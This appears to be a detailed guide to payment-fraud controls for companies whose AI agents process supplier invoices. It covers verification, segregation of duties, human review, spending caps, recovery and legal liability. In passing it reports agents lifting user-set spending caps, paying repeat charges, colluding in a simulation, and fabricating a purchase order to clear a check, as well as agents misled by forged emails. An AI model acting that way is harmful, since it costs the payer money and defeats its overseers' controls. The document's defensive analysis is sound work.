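For a **small test payment**, the manufacturer sends, say, 0.37 euros to the new account and asks the supplier how much arrived. A correct answer proves only that the person answering can see the account, and that person could be a thief. The manufacturer therefore has to ask a contact already on file. A real supplier that has received nothing will say so, which exposes the fraud. If the manufacturer just waits to see whether the payment bounces, it learns only that the account exists and accepts money.

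A **bank letter** states who holds an account. The supplier asks its bank for one and forwards it. A genuine letter proves about as much as a name match on the day the bank wrote it. But anyone can forge a PDF, and Baltimore's staff accepted a fraudulent voided cheque. An agent can't authenticate a letter by finding the right name in it, because a forger would include that name too. The manufacturer would have to check with the bank, using contact details it found independently, and the bank may refuse to discuss a customer.

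A **commercial ownership database** links companies to their bank accounts. Trustpair says it identifies the company, validates the account, and then ties the company's registration to the account, with coverage of 195 countries. Such a database can help with accounts that no name-check scheme covers. The strength of the evidence depends on the source of the link. Confirmation from the account's bank is strong evidence, but a record that other customers have paid the account is weaker, because the same fraudster may have deceived them too. Trustpair gives no error rates in the interview.

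With an **authenticated supplier portal**, a registered employee of the supplier logs in, ideally with a second factor such as a code on a phone, and confirms the new bank account. This proves only that the person has the login, which could be stolen. An intruder in the supplier's mailbox could also get in if the portal sends password resets there. The manufacturer can make this harder by requiring confirmation from a second registered user whose details haven't changed recently.

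### A real account opened by criminals

The $1.2 million case reported by Security Magazine is a hard test for all these methods. The intruder in the chief executive's mailbox persuaded the supplier's own bank to open a real account, presumably in the supplier's name. The likely results would be:

| Check | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Payee-name check | Match, because the bank's records name the supplier |
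| Bank letter | Genuine, if the fraudster asks the bank for one |
| Test payment, confirmed by email | The fraudster reports the right amount |
| Ownership database | A match if it relies on the bank, or no record because the account is new |
| Supplier portal | Confirmed, if the fraudster can reset a password by email |
| Callback to the finance department | Staff don't recognise the account |

The callback works best because it is the only one of these checks in which the clerk asks people who know where the supplier wants its money. The clerk should ask for the finance department rather than the chief executive's office, where an assistant might look for the answer in the compromised mailbox. If the clerk can't reach anyone, the manufacturer can delay the payment, or pay the old account if it has evidence that the supplier still uses it.

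This method is harder than ordinary invoice fraud, since the criminals have to deceive a bank as well as the payer. A name check is still worthwhile because it stops fraudsters who have only an account in somebody else's name.

### What an agent can do itself

An agent can run a name check or a database search, since both take and return data. PYMNTS reports that account checks are moving into the APIs and treasury platforms that companies use to start payments. The agent can also send a test payment and prepare the notes for a callback.

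The agent should not choose whom to ask. If told to "confirm with the supplier", it may take the phone number from the latest email signature, or search the web and find the fraudster's website. A callback to that number is worthless. So is a test payment confirmed through that number, a portal invitation sent to an address in the request, or a call to the "bank" at the number on a forged letter, because one fraudster could answer all of them.

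The payment software should instead fill in the supplier's contact details from a field the agent can't edit. A person can then make the call, or an agent with voice software can, if it is restricted to that number. The manufacturer should protect a supplier's phone number and email address as carefully as its account number, and confirm any change through the old contact details before using the new ones for a callback.

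## Approval workflows and human review

A callback offers no protection if the agent responsible for arranging it can also record that it took place. Finance departments dealt with the same problem among employees long before AI by dividing the work on each payment between several people. A company can lose that division without noticing when it hands the work to an agent.

### What the existing controls catch

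The table shows what each common control does, on its own, about a wrong value behind the Polish invoice.

| Control | False account number | Wrong price | Wrong exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segregation of duties | Stops an insider acting alone, but not an outsider who deceives the person responsible | Makes it harder for a buyer to inflate a price and share the gain | Little effect |
| A second person releases the payment | Only if that person has a separate record to compare | Only if the total looks odd | Only if the total looks odd |
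| Approval threshold | No, because the amount stays the same | Only if the error pushes the amount over the threshold | Only if the error pushes the amount over the threshold |
| Three-way match | No | Yes, if the purchase order is right and the error exceeds the tolerance | No |
| Exception queue | Only if a rule or an agent flags it | Only if a rule or an agent flags it | Only if a rule or an agent flags it |

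Segregation of duties mainly guards against dishonest insiders. An employee who replaces a supplier's account number with a cousin's still needs someone else to approve a payment. The rule does less against an outsider who deceives an honest employee, because everyone later in the process relies on what that employee entered.

Many companies also have one person prepare the payment file and another release it at the bank. The second person would probably stop a transfer of 1.849 million euros for pump housings. But a Polish account number has 28 characters in its international form, and hardly anyone could spot a false one by looking at it.

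Approval thresholds send larger payments to more senior people. Suppose a department head can approve up to 10,000 euros, and anything larger goes to the finance director. If someone has changed a supplier's account number, the director still sees a familiar supplier and the expected 100,000 euros. If a misplaced decimal point in the exchange rate means the same payment is calculated as 10,000 euros, it goes to the department head instead. A dishonest supplier who knows the threshold can also avoid the director's review by splitting one large invoice into several small ones.

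The three-way match checks goods thoroughly, so people can easily overrate it. Normally only the invoice shows a bank account, and none of the three documents shows the day's exchange rate, so the match can't check either. It also treats the purchase order's price as correct. For services such as consulting, there is usually nothing to count on arrival, so the match depends on somebody confirming that the work was done.

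An agent can also defeat the match between invoice and purchase order while trying to be helpful. If an invoice arrives without a purchase order, an agent with permission to create orders might clear the exception by drafting one from the invoice. The two documents then agree only because the agent copied one from the other. Clerks sometimes do this too. Software can prevent it by sending any order created after its invoice to a person for review.

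An exception queue is the list of invoices that failed a check and are waiting for human review. Reviewers never see an invoice that the agent passed by mistake, so the queue's usefulness depends on how accurately the agent flags invoices, which varies a great deal. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) had language models build agents for seven office jobs, one of which was to check supplier invoices against contracts and company policy and flag anomalies. Each model built its agent three times, and the score counts the worst of the three results on each of 60 test cases.

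The invoice agents built by Claude Opus 5 scored 97% in one set-up, but only 26% when the researchers added a stage in which the model wrote its own tests and used them to improve its agent. Agents built by GPT-5.5 scored from 0% to 81%, depending on the software around the model. One invoice agent built by Claude Opus 4.8 gained 55 points on the model's own test but none on the unseen cases. A company should therefore test an invoice agent on old invoices whose errors it already knows, and keep those invoices away from whoever builds the agent.

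### When one agent holds every permission

Suppose the manufacturer gives a single agent access to its mailbox, purchasing system, vendor master file and bank connection. A fraudster posing as the Polish supplier emails to say it has changed banks, and the agent updates the file. A genuine invoice then arrives with the supplier's true account number. The agent detects the mismatch but, because of the earlier email, assumes the invoice still shows the old account and pays the fraudster.

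The agent edited the file, approved the invoice and released the money, all based on one mistaken belief. With separation of duties, a different person would have handled each step, and any of them could have asked about the new account.

The manufacturer can restore the separation by giving each job its own login and permissions:

| Identity | What it may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | Read emails and invoices, draft invoice entries, request changes to supplier records | Edit supplier records, approve invoices, pay |
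| Purchasing agent | Draft purchase orders | Record deliveries, approve invoices, edit contract prices |
| Payment agent | Assemble a payment file from approved invoices | Edit supplier records or invoices, release the file |
| Finance staff | Approve changes to records, release payments | Approve or release anything they prepared themselves |

The accounting system and the bank have to enforce the limits on each agent's permissions. If an agent is only instructed to "never edit bank details", it still has permission to edit them, and a persuasive email may lead it to do so. Dividing permissions among agents also fails if a supervising agent can direct all the others, or if an agent can grant itself new permissions, because an attacker could then get every permission by deceiving that one agent.

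This approach fits the widely used internal control framework published by COSO, a committee of American accounting and finance bodies. Under the 2013 edition, companies should separate incompatible duties and find alternative controls where separation isn't practical. COSO has since issued guidance on generative AI, according to Deloitte's *COSO AI framework*.

*AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the American Institute of CPAs advises auditors to find out early in an audit how far a company relies on AI, directly in its accounting or indirectly through other departments. To check segregation of duties, an auditor would do better to look at the list of permissions in each system than at a diagram of the agents, because four differently named agents may all share one login.

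The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, has given its examiners a framework for judging banks' use of AI, including in payments. It covers both human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls. As these terms are usually used, a person in the loop must act before the system can proceed, while a person on the loop watches and can step in. The distinction is also useful to the manufacturer, whose finance staff look through the agent's payments only afterwards and so are at best on the loop.

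### Do two agents count as two people?

Separating duties limits what any one person can do and lets a second person check for mistakes before money is sent. Giving two agents separate logins can limit what each can do, even if they run on the same model. An attacker who takes over the agent that reads email still can't release a payment, as long as that agent can't instruct the payment agent.

Copies of the same model provide much less of a second judgement when they check each other's payments, because they tend to make the same mistakes. A second agent could still help if it had different evidence, such as the edit history of the supplier's record, but most of the protection would then come from the evidence.

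People also deter one another. An employee who needs a colleague's help to steal risks being reported for asking. It isn't clear that agents deter each other in this way, since some agents in the coffee-trading simulation colluded readily while another refused.

Two agents that run on the same model should have separate permissions but count as one reviewer. If company policy requires two people to approve a new bank account, approval from two agents shouldn't satisfy that requirement.

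### Does human approval prevent losses?

A human reviewer would plausibly stop a wrong payment prepared by an accounts payable agent if the reviewer sees it before the money leaves, has evidence the agent did not supply, is attentive and can refuse it. Human approval is a common defence of using these agents, but each of these conditions can fail in practice.

Timing is the easiest part to get right. Reviewing payments afterwards can reveal a fraud, but by then the money may be out of reach. The manufacturer needs to leave time for review between the agent's work and the bank transfer, and to decide what happens if nobody responds. If payments go out at five o'clock unless someone objects, one could go out unreviewed because the reviewer is off sick.

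A reviewer needs evidence from outside the agent, and from a source that whoever corrupted the data doesn't control. An agent that has accepted a false account number will present the payment as routine, perhaps with a note that the supplier recently changed banks. A reviewer who reads only that note has no independent evidence that the account number is correct. The vendor master file is a separate source, but it will show the same false number if the fraudster has already got it into the file.

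Good evidence helps only if the reviewer looks at it. Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of checking for themselves. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) demonstrated it with a simulated flight task. Participants with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at monitoring than participants without one. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when accurate instruments contradicted it. Approving invoices is a different job, but the reviewer is in a similar position because the agent is nearly always right.

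A high volume of payments makes this worse. If one payment a year would go to a fraudster, a person who approves all of the manufacturer's 2,000 monthly invoices will review about 24,000 payments for each one they should stop. Adding warnings may not help. Srivastava and Paul found that seven fraud detectors, each set to flag 10% of honest activity, together flagged 47%. A reviewer who gets a warning on nearly half of all payments will soon learn to click through the warnings.

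The Medius survey and the Baltimore case suggest that real finance departments have this problem, but neither shows how often reviewers miss a false value. A company could measure this by occasionally planting false account numbers in the queue, blocking any real payment to them, and counting how many its reviewers find. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans.

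Finally, a reviewer may see the problem and still feel unable to say no. A junior employee may expect trouble for holding up a payment that the chief executive wants, and fraudsters have long exploited this fear.

### The alleged $129 million fraud

A criminal case in New York shows how an approver can fail and how someone later in the payment process can still stop the money. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), the indictment was unsealed on 5 November 2026. Police arrested the three defendants in Spain and Britain between June and September, and extradition requests are pending. "Super intelligence" is the department's term for AI. The allegations remain unproven and concern fraudsters' use of AI; human employees sent the money.

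According to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), a group targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half, often through their accounting departments. An employee would get an email that appeared to come from the chief executive and asked for help with a confidential deal. A phone or video call followed, in which AI imitated the executive's voice and sometimes face. The supposed executive then referred the employee to another impostor, who posed as a lawyer at a major firm and told the employee where to wire the money.

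In October 2024, an employee of a New York investment firm authorised a transfer of $2.85 million in this way. The firm's operations department stopped it at the last moment (Edelson, 2026, *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*). Brinsa, in *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money*, notes that the indictment covers this in only half a sentence and doesn't explain why the department stepped in. A month later, a bank in Rhode Island lost about $2.68 million to the same scheme.

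The New York employee was a human approver with time to think and the authority to refuse, but had no evidence from outside the fraud. The lawyer's name came from the same email as the request, so calling the lawyer wasn't an independent check, though it may have felt like one. Looking the lawyer up wouldn't have helped much either, because the group generally used the names of real lawyers at real firms.

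The group had also prepared for an employee who wanted to ask a colleague. Brinsa quotes a handwritten script for the lawyer's calls. If the employee asked whether anyone else had signed a confidentiality agreement, the lawyer was to say that the chief executive had expected this question and that the answer was "not yet". After that, talking to a colleague even in private would have seemed disloyal to the chief executive.

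The back office was in a better position because it could still hold the transfer after the authorised person had approved it. It may have had different evidence, or it may just have been under less pressure, since nobody is known to have phoned it in the chief executive's voice. A company that copies the arrangement without knowing the back office's reason can't be sure which part of it worked.

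The losses are also not evidence that human approval usually fails. *CEO-spoofing scammers indicted for using AI* (Greig, 2026) lists alleged losses at six organisations, from $2.6 million at the Rhode Island bank to $11.5 million at a British technology company. They total nearly $32 million, an average of about $5.3 million. If these victims were typical, about 24 organisations lost the $129 million, out of thousands that the group targeted. There were more victims if the six lost more than most, but the great majority of attempts probably still failed. Some employees must have refused or checked, and others may never have opened the email.

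### What a review costs

Whether a company can afford human review depends on the size of its payments. In Agentic Commerce Bench, Srivastava and Paul found that software misses much of the fraud in small online purchases. They also calculated what it would cost to have people review the payments the software flags, assuming one dollar per review. The median payment in their data was 0.7 cents, so one review would cost 143 times as much as the median payment. In the test traffic, protecting $18 of payments would have required $123 of review. Even at ten cents per review, the detector would have cost more to run than the payments were worth.

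They then kept the detector's performance and the one-dollar review fixed and varied the median payment. The costs here include fraud that the detector misses:

| Median payment | Total cost as a multiple of the payments protected |
|---|---|
| $0.007 | 7.2 |
| $0.05 | 1.2 |
| $0.50 | 0.30 |
| $5 | 0.22 |
| $500 | 0.21 |

For a median payment of *m* dollars, these figures closely fit the formula

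*cost multiple ≈ 0.21 + 0.049 ÷ m*.

The second term is the cost of review, which shrinks as payments grow. The multiple falls to 1 for payments of about six cents, close to the five cents that Srivastava and Paul give as the break-even point. The remaining 0.21 is mostly missed fraud. More than a fifth of the simulated test sessions contained an attack, so that figure isn't a forecast for ordinary companies.

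Srivastava and Paul conclude that when payments are a fraction of a cent, a person can't review each one and can only examine the agent once enough suspicious activity has built up. For larger payments, a careful review might take 20 euros of staff time. That is negligible for a 100,000-euro invoice but half the value of a 40-euro order of screws, so the manufacturer might check only a sample of its small invoices. It can afford to review all the large ones, but it is hard to keep reviewers attentive through thousands of payments that are almost all correct.

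### Approving payments or approving changes

The manufacturer can make better use of its reviewers by having them approve changes to reference data, such as a new account number or contract price, instead of every payment that uses the data.

| What goes wrong | Approving every payment | Approving every change |
|---|---|---|
| A forged email asks for a new account number | The reviewer sees only the new number | The reviewer sees both numbers and the request |
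| A buyer raises the contract price from 430 to 559 zloty | The invoice matches the raised price | The reviewer sees a 30% increase |
| An intruder edits the vendor master file directly | The payment looks normal | No request reaches the reviewer |
| The supplier bills for goods it didn't deliver | The reviewer can compare the goods receipt | Misses it, because no reference data changed |
| The exchange-rate feed is wrong | The reviewer notices only a large error | Impractical, because the rate changes every day |

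Suppose that each month brings ten new account numbers, five new suppliers and 60 price changes. At 15 minutes for each account or supplier and three minutes for each price, reviewing these changes takes less than seven hours. Approving the month's 2,000 payments at two minutes each takes about 67 hours, and two minutes isn't enough to verify an account. A forged request is also easier to spot when reviewing changes. If one arrives each year, it is one of only 120 account changes, and the reviewer can compare the new number with the old one.

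Approving changes protects only against those that go through the approval process. The manufacturer still needs its separate list of approved accounts to catch direct edits to the file. The three-way match is still needed to check deliveries and catch overcharges, and comparing two sources is still needed to check the exchange rate. People should also keep approving the largest payments, where a mistake costs the most, and the first payment to any account, where a mistake is most likely.

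For the Polish supplier, the whole process could work like this:

1. An email announces a new bank account. The intake agent files a change request with the original email attached, and the software puts the supplier's payments on hold.
2. A clerk calls the supplier on the phone number in the signed contract and records the answer.
3. A manager who didn't make the call approves or rejects the change. The screen shows the old and new account numbers, the result of the payee-name check and the clerk's note. Ordinary software fetches all of these, so the manager doesn't depend on the agent's summary.
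4. If the manager approves, the software updates the vendor master file and the separate list of approved accounts. No agent can edit either one.
5. When the invoice arrives, an agent matches it with the purchase order and goods receipt. Software repeats the arithmetic and sends any difference above the tolerance to the exception queue.
6. On the day of payment, software takes the exchange rate from the source named in the contract, compares it with a second source and calculates the amount in euros.
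7. The payment agent assembles the file. Software removes any payment whose account number isn't on the approved list for that supplier.
8. The treasurer releases the file at the bank with a personal login. New accounts, first payments and the largest amounts appear at the top, with the evidence for each.

The process protects against a forged email, an agent that acts on it, and a single dishonest employee. A fraudster who controls both the supplier's mailbox and its phone line could still get through, and so could a clerk and a manager working together. The process would also miss a supplier that overcharges by less than the tolerance.

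The treasurer also needs explicit permission to hold any payment without giving a reason, even one the chief executive seems to have demanded by phone, because the caller may be someone else.

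## Limiting losses, recovering money and deciding who pays

A fraudster who controls both the Polish supplier's mailbox and its phone line can make a false account number pass every check, and the treasurer will release the payment because nothing about it looks wrong. The manufacturer's loss depends on how much it sends before someone notices the fraud and how much it recovers.

### The most a false account can cost

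For a single false account number, the loss has an upper limit:

*loss ≤ largest payment allowed × payments made before discovery − money recovered*

Suppose the manufacturer pays this supplier 100,000 euros a week, and the supplier complains only after four payments have failed to arrive. If the manufacturer recovers none of the money, it loses 400,000 euros. It could instead have sent 1,000 euros to the new account and held the rest until the supplier confirmed receipt on a known phone number. The supplier would have said that nothing had arrived, limiting the loss to 1,000 euros.

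| What the manufacturer does | Largest payment (euros) | Payments before discovery | Recovered (euros) | Loss (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays in full until the supplier complains | 100,000 | 4 | 0 | 400,000 |
| The same, but recovers the last payment | 100,000 | 4 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Limits a changed account to 20,000 euros a week | 20,000 | 4 | 0 | 80,000 |
| Asks the supplier about the first full payment | 100,000 | 1 | 0 | 100,000 |
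| Sends a small first payment and holds the rest | 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 1,000 |

The manufacturer loses the whole diverted sum, because paying a stranger doesn't normally settle its debt to the supplier for the housings. A wrong price or exchange rate causes a loss far below the limit, since the manufacturer owed most of each payment anyway.

A cap on each payment is weak on its own because an agent can pay very often. Suppose an agent has a cap of 1,000 euros per payment, and a fault makes it repeat a 1,000-euro purchase every minute. It could spend 480,000 euros in eight hours. A daily cap of 5,000 euros would stop it after five purchases.

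Some agents pay twice for the same thing. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), sellers asked agents to pay again for data they had already bought. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine times, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 of the benchmark's adversarial tasks, and GPT-6 Luna passed two.

The benchmark recommends setting each model's spending authority by its measured performance. This makes sense for the kinds of fraud the test covers, but 112 of its 141 recorded scams were repeat charges or prices above the list price, so a good score is not a reason to relax the limits on payments to a new bank account.

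### Choosing limits and paying for them

A cap of 150,000 euros per payment would stop the 1.849 million euro payment caused by an inverted exchange rate, but not a diverted invoice of the usual size. A weekly cap of 110,000 euros for the Polish supplier would also stop a second full-sized invoice in the same week, whether duplicate or forged. A daily cap across all suppliers helps if someone changes many account numbers the night before a payment run. The manufacturer can set this cap much lower if it covers only accounts added or changed in the past month, because ordinary payments then don't count towards it.

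The list of permitted payees has to contain account numbers. If it contains only names, a forged number passes under the supplier's name.

Holding payments after a supplier's bank details change gives people time to find out that the change is false. But if nobody contacts the supplier during a ten-day hold, the fraudster may receive the money ten days later. On the first day of the hold, the manufacturer should notify every contact it had for the supplier before the change, by post as well as by email and phone. A letter may reach the supplier even if the fraudster controls its email account and phone line.

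A small first payment won't help if the fraudster answers the confirmation call. After that, only the caps and the supplier's eventual complaint limit the loss.

The manufacturer can detect a diverted payment by comparing its ledger with a supplier statement, which is the supplier's own list of its invoices and the money it has received. If the statement shows an invoice as unpaid that the manufacturer has paid, the money may have gone elsewhere. Comparing the ledger with the bank statement can't reveal this. An intruder in the supplier's mailbox could alter the supplier statement, so it should come from someone who had no part in the change of account. A monthly comparison is also too slow for weekly payments, so the manufacturer should separately ask the supplier whether it received the first full payment to a new account.

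Finally, someone must be able to stop the agent. Shutting down the language model may leave scheduled payments in the bank's queue, so the treasurer needs a way to revoke the agent's bank login and cancel those payments. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, applies the same idea to whole payment networks, where withdrawing an agent's access could act as a "kill switch".

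The costs below are rough estimates for the manufacturer, with its 2,000 invoices, ten account changes and five new suppliers a month:

| Control | Late payments | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Caps | Unusually large or urgent orders wait for approval | 15 minutes per exception |
| List of permitted payees | A new supplier's first invoice may wait | Under 4 hours a month for 15 accounts |
| Ten-day hold | Up to ten days after each change | A few minutes per notice, plus complaints |
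| Small first payment | A day or two | 20 minutes for the extra transfer and call |
| Supplier statements | None | About 8 hours a month for the 50 largest suppliers |
| Stopping the agent | About 95 invoices wait each working day | About 8 hours a day to pay them by hand |

Holding a 100,000-euro invoice for ten days costs about 274 euros if the supplier charges 10% a year for late payment. If a fraudulent change would otherwise cost 400,000 euros and the hold would expose it, the hold pays for itself when more than about one change in 1,460 is fraudulent. The hold often costs nothing because many invoices aren't due yet, but losing a 2% early-payment discount would cost 2,000 euros.

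### Keeping the limits out of the agent's reach

A spending limit that exists only in an agent's instructions doesn't restrict the agent's permissions, and a limit on a settings page gives little more protection if the agent can change the settings. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that in tests by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale, nine of ten frontier models lifted spending caps that users had set.

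*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and also examined five commercial agents. The commercial agents tended to offer AI guardrails, rather than firmer limits, as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and users could not always control the guardrails.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends setting spending caps, approved payees and time limits as close to the wallet as possible. For an ordinary transfer, the bank is the place to set them. The EU regulation that introduced payee-name checks also lets customers set a maximum per payment or per day for instant transfers. The bank enforces this maximum whatever data the agent relies on, provided the agent's login can't be used to change it.

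*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tests how much a check outside the model helps prevent unauthorized transfers. Uchibeke took 4,371 messages that people had written in a public prize contest to trick a simulated bank's payment agent and replayed them to 14 models, with and without ordinary software that checked each transfer against the agent's permissions. Where the rules allowed only listed payees, the agents sent money to an unlisted one in 140 of 76,842 runs without the software and in none of 69,297 runs with it.

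Many of these runs reused messages from the same contest session, so they aren't independent. Uchibeke therefore also calculates an upper limit for the 790 sessions behind them. Since none failed, the true failure rate per session is probably below 3 ÷ 790, or 0.38%. Uchibeke's company makes this kind of software, but the result is unsurprising because a correctly configured list blocks every payee that isn't on it. The models alone failed in fewer than 0.2% of runs, which is still too often for a company whose payments reach 100,000 euros.

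The software achieved this while still allowing 25,370 payments to listed payees. Under the strictest rules that still allowed payments, all 14 models paid the listed payee in response to 63% of the messages. Uchibeke doesn't count these payments as failures because the rules permitted them. But the software would also have approved them if the list had contained a fraudster's account number.

Limits that people can lift are also weaker than they look. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without a professional software background, some of whom wrote standing rules telling an agent what to allow, what to ask about and what never to do. Under these rules, the agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond the users' requests, 133 of them after a user's approval. If the manufacturer's software asks a busy manager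 to click "approve" whenever a cap is breached, the cap may not hold for long, so raising it should require two people and a delay.

### Getting the money back

A company that discovers a diverted payment should call its bank immediately and ask for a recall, which is a request for the receiving bank to return the money. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* advises victims to also request a letter of indemnity, a promise to cover the receiving bank's losses if it returns money it should have kept.

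Victims should also report the fraud to the police, because banks may respond faster to the police than to victims. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), lawyers for house buyers who had wired over $449,000 to a fraudster in 2025 contacted the receiving bank without success. After the FBI asked for a freeze, the bank replied that the full amount was still in the account. Luck helped the Oregon city office that reported a $6 million loss. The receiving account had been frozen a month earlier because of another victim's case, so the receiving bank questioned the transfer and the city's bank could recall it.

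American authorities publish figures for the cases they handle. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, deals with money that has gone abroad.

| Cases | Reported stolen | Frozen | Returned to victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, transfers within the US, 2025 | $833m | $507m (61%) | Not given |
| FBI, international transfers, 2025 | $331m | $172m (52%) | Not given |
| FinCEN, financial year 2025 | $363m | $182m (50%) | $95.5m (26%) |

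The FBI's 61% "recovery rate" counts frozen money that victims don't yet have. FinCEN had returned only about half of what its partners froze that year, though more may follow. The average victim probably recovers less than these figures suggest, because the figures exclude unreported fraud and cases that didn't meet the FBI's criteria.

Reporting a fraudulent transfer quickly makes recovery much more likely, but there is little data on how much more. FinCEN has the best chance of recovering a transfer when victims report it within 72 hours (FinCEN, 2026). CertifID's *Wire transfer fraud recovery*, a guide from a company that sells fraud protection, quotes a former US Secret Service official who saw success rates drop to "the low single digits" after 24 hours. By either account, the manufacturer in the weekly example is unlikely to recover its first three payments, since each is at least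 a week old when the supplier complains, but it might still recover the fourth.

Instant payments leave the least time to stop a loss because they arrive within seconds. Mastercard's *Uniting against account-to-account fraud* (2025) warns that nobody can reverse them after processing. The company can cancel an ordinary transfer before its bank sends it, but after that, getting the money back depends on the receiving bank. A confirmed blockchain payment may involve no bank that could help return the money, so recovery can depend on finding the recipient, as it did after the Bankrbot attack.

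Even after a payment is final, police may still be able to freeze the money as it moves through other accounts. PYMNTS's *Banks Deploy AI to Chase Stolen Funds After Instant Payments Clear* reports that Indian authorities have returned about 82 billion of nearly 200 billion rupees stolen through networks of mule accounts, which criminals use to pass money on. However, the article calls recovery after settlement impractical, and it doesn't give the share of the stolen money that travelled by instant payment. The manufacturer can gain some time by using a slower transfer for the first payments to any new account.

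### Who bears the loss in the United States

When a payer gives the right name but a false account number, American law usually leaves the payer with the loss. The rules are in Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. The D.C. Council's *Misdescription of beneficiary* gives the District of Columbia's version with the official commentary:

- If the receiving bank doesn't know that the name and number belong to different people, it may rely on the number. It has no duty to compare them.
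- The payer then bears the loss if it had notice that banks may pay by number alone. Its bank can prove this with a statement that the payer once signed.
- If the payer's bank can't prove notice, that bank bears the loss.
- If the receiving bank knew about the mismatch and paid anyway, it bears the loss.

Whoever bears the loss can try to recover the money from the recipient, but an innocent recipient may be allowed to keep it. In the commentary's example, a thief uses a diverted transfer to buy gems. The merchant took the money in good faith as payment, so the only remaining claim is against the thief.

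*Studco v. 1st Advantage*, a 2025 decision by a federal appeals court, shows how hard it is to make the receiving bank pay. Quimbee's *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* explains that a hacker broke into the email system of Studco's steel supplier and told Studco that the supplier had changed banks. *Fourth Circuit Limits Beneficiary Bank Liability in BEC Schemes, Requires Actual Knowledge* (Hardy, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports that Studco, a metal fabricator, didn't verify the change despite the emails' poor grammar and inconsistent phone numbers, and sent over $550,000 to the personal account of a woman whom the fraudsters had also deceived.

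The payments carried the supplier's name, and the credit union's software warned that it didn't match the name on the account. The software produced hundreds to thousands of such warnings a day, and nobody read them. The trial court held that the credit union should have discovered the fraud. The appeals court reversed because the law requires actual knowledge by an individual employee, and "should have known" is not enough.

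One judge thought the credit union might have known about the mismatch before the last two transfers. He still agreed with the outcome because, in his view, a payer must claim from its own bank, which can then pursue the receiving bank. The majority did not decide that point.

The decision gives receiving banks an incentive not to read warnings, since a bank whose staff never read a warning is less likely to have actual knowledge of a mismatch. Nacha's new requirement that banks monitor incoming payments may counteract this incentive if it leads more banks to read their warnings.

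### Refunds in Europe and Britain

In the European Union, if the manufacturer's bank fails to carry out a required payee-name check and the money reaches the wrong account as a result, the bank must refund the manufacturer without delay. If the payee's bank caused the failure, it must compensate the manufacturer's bank.

A bank that carried out the check properly isn't liable for paying the account number it received. If the agent sends 100,000 euros despite a "no match", the manufacturer will probably bear the loss. A company that opted out of checks on its payment files has little basis for complaining that its bank didn't make them. The manufacturer also has no claim over a Polish bank's failure to answer, because Polish banks don't have to take part yet.

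Britain goes further, but mainly for individuals. Since October 2024, banks there have had to reimburse many customers who were tricked into authorising a payment. The only businesses covered are microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. The scheme began with a limit of £85,000 per claim and doesn't cover international payments. A British company the size of the manufacturer would be too large to qualify, and its payments to Poland would be excluded anyway.

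The PSR (2026), Britain's payments regulator, reports that victims got back 89% of the money in claims closed in the first quarter of 2026. The figure covers only scams that qualify for reimbursement under the scheme. The consumer group Which? found that banks were rejecting a growing share of claims as out of scope.

### What insurance leaves out

Many crime insurance policies exclude money that a company hands over voluntarily, even if the company was deceived. Insurers often sell separate cover for these losses, with a lower limit and sometimes on condition that the company verifies changes to bank details.

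American courts have disagreed about insurance policies that cover "computer fraud". In 2016, an appeals court ruled against Apache, an oil company that had paid about $7 million to fraudsters posing as a supplier. An employee had called to verify the new account, but used the phone number in the forged letter. The court considered the fraudulent email incidental to payments that Apache had authorised. In 2018, another appeals court ruled for American Tooling Center, a manufacturer that had lost about $834,000 in a similar fraud under a different policy.

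Insurers also have an interest in fast reporting. Coalition, which sells cyber insurance, puts the average loss from fraudulent transfers in 2024 at $185,000. Its policyholders pay a smaller part of the loss themselves if they report it within 72 hours.

If an insurance policy covers transfers that an "employee" makes after being deceived, the insurer could refuse a claim for money an AI agent sent, because no employee was deceived. Before the manufacturer lets the agent pay anyone, it should get written confirmation from its insurer of whether the policy covers such transfers.

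### When an agent gave the order

A bank will generally treat an order from the manufacturer's agent as the manufacturer's own. Under Article 4A, an American bank can usually do this if the order passed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the bank and customer had agreed on. An agent with the manufacturer's login will pass that procedure even if it has accepted a forged invoice. The manufacturer is then in much the same position as if the invoice had deceived a clerk.

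The law is less settled when an agent goes beyond what its user wanted. *Agentic payments and the new fraud landscape for retailers*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, deals mostly with consumers, whose payment providers must refund payments the consumer didn't authorise. A customer might say "my agent did it but I didn't ask them to" after the agent used valid credentials to buy something the customer never intended. The firm thinks new legislation may be needed to divide such losses fairly. Signed mandates can help establish what happened, but Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) points out that they don't help a user whose agent bought something without approval.

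The manufacturer could also try to recover its loss from the company that sold it the agent. Its chances would depend on the contract and on where the false account number came from. If the agent paid the account listed in the vendor master file, the seller could argue that the agent had worked as intended and that the manufacturer had supplied the false number. Without a public case of this kind of loss, it is hard to know how a court would decide.

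Fortune (2026) describes a proposed protocol that would lock up funds in advance and reimburse users when an agent fails. Its developers expect the main difficulty to be pricing the risk, since an insurer needs to know how often agents fail and how much each failure costs. A spending cap that the agent cannot change at least limits how much each failure costs.
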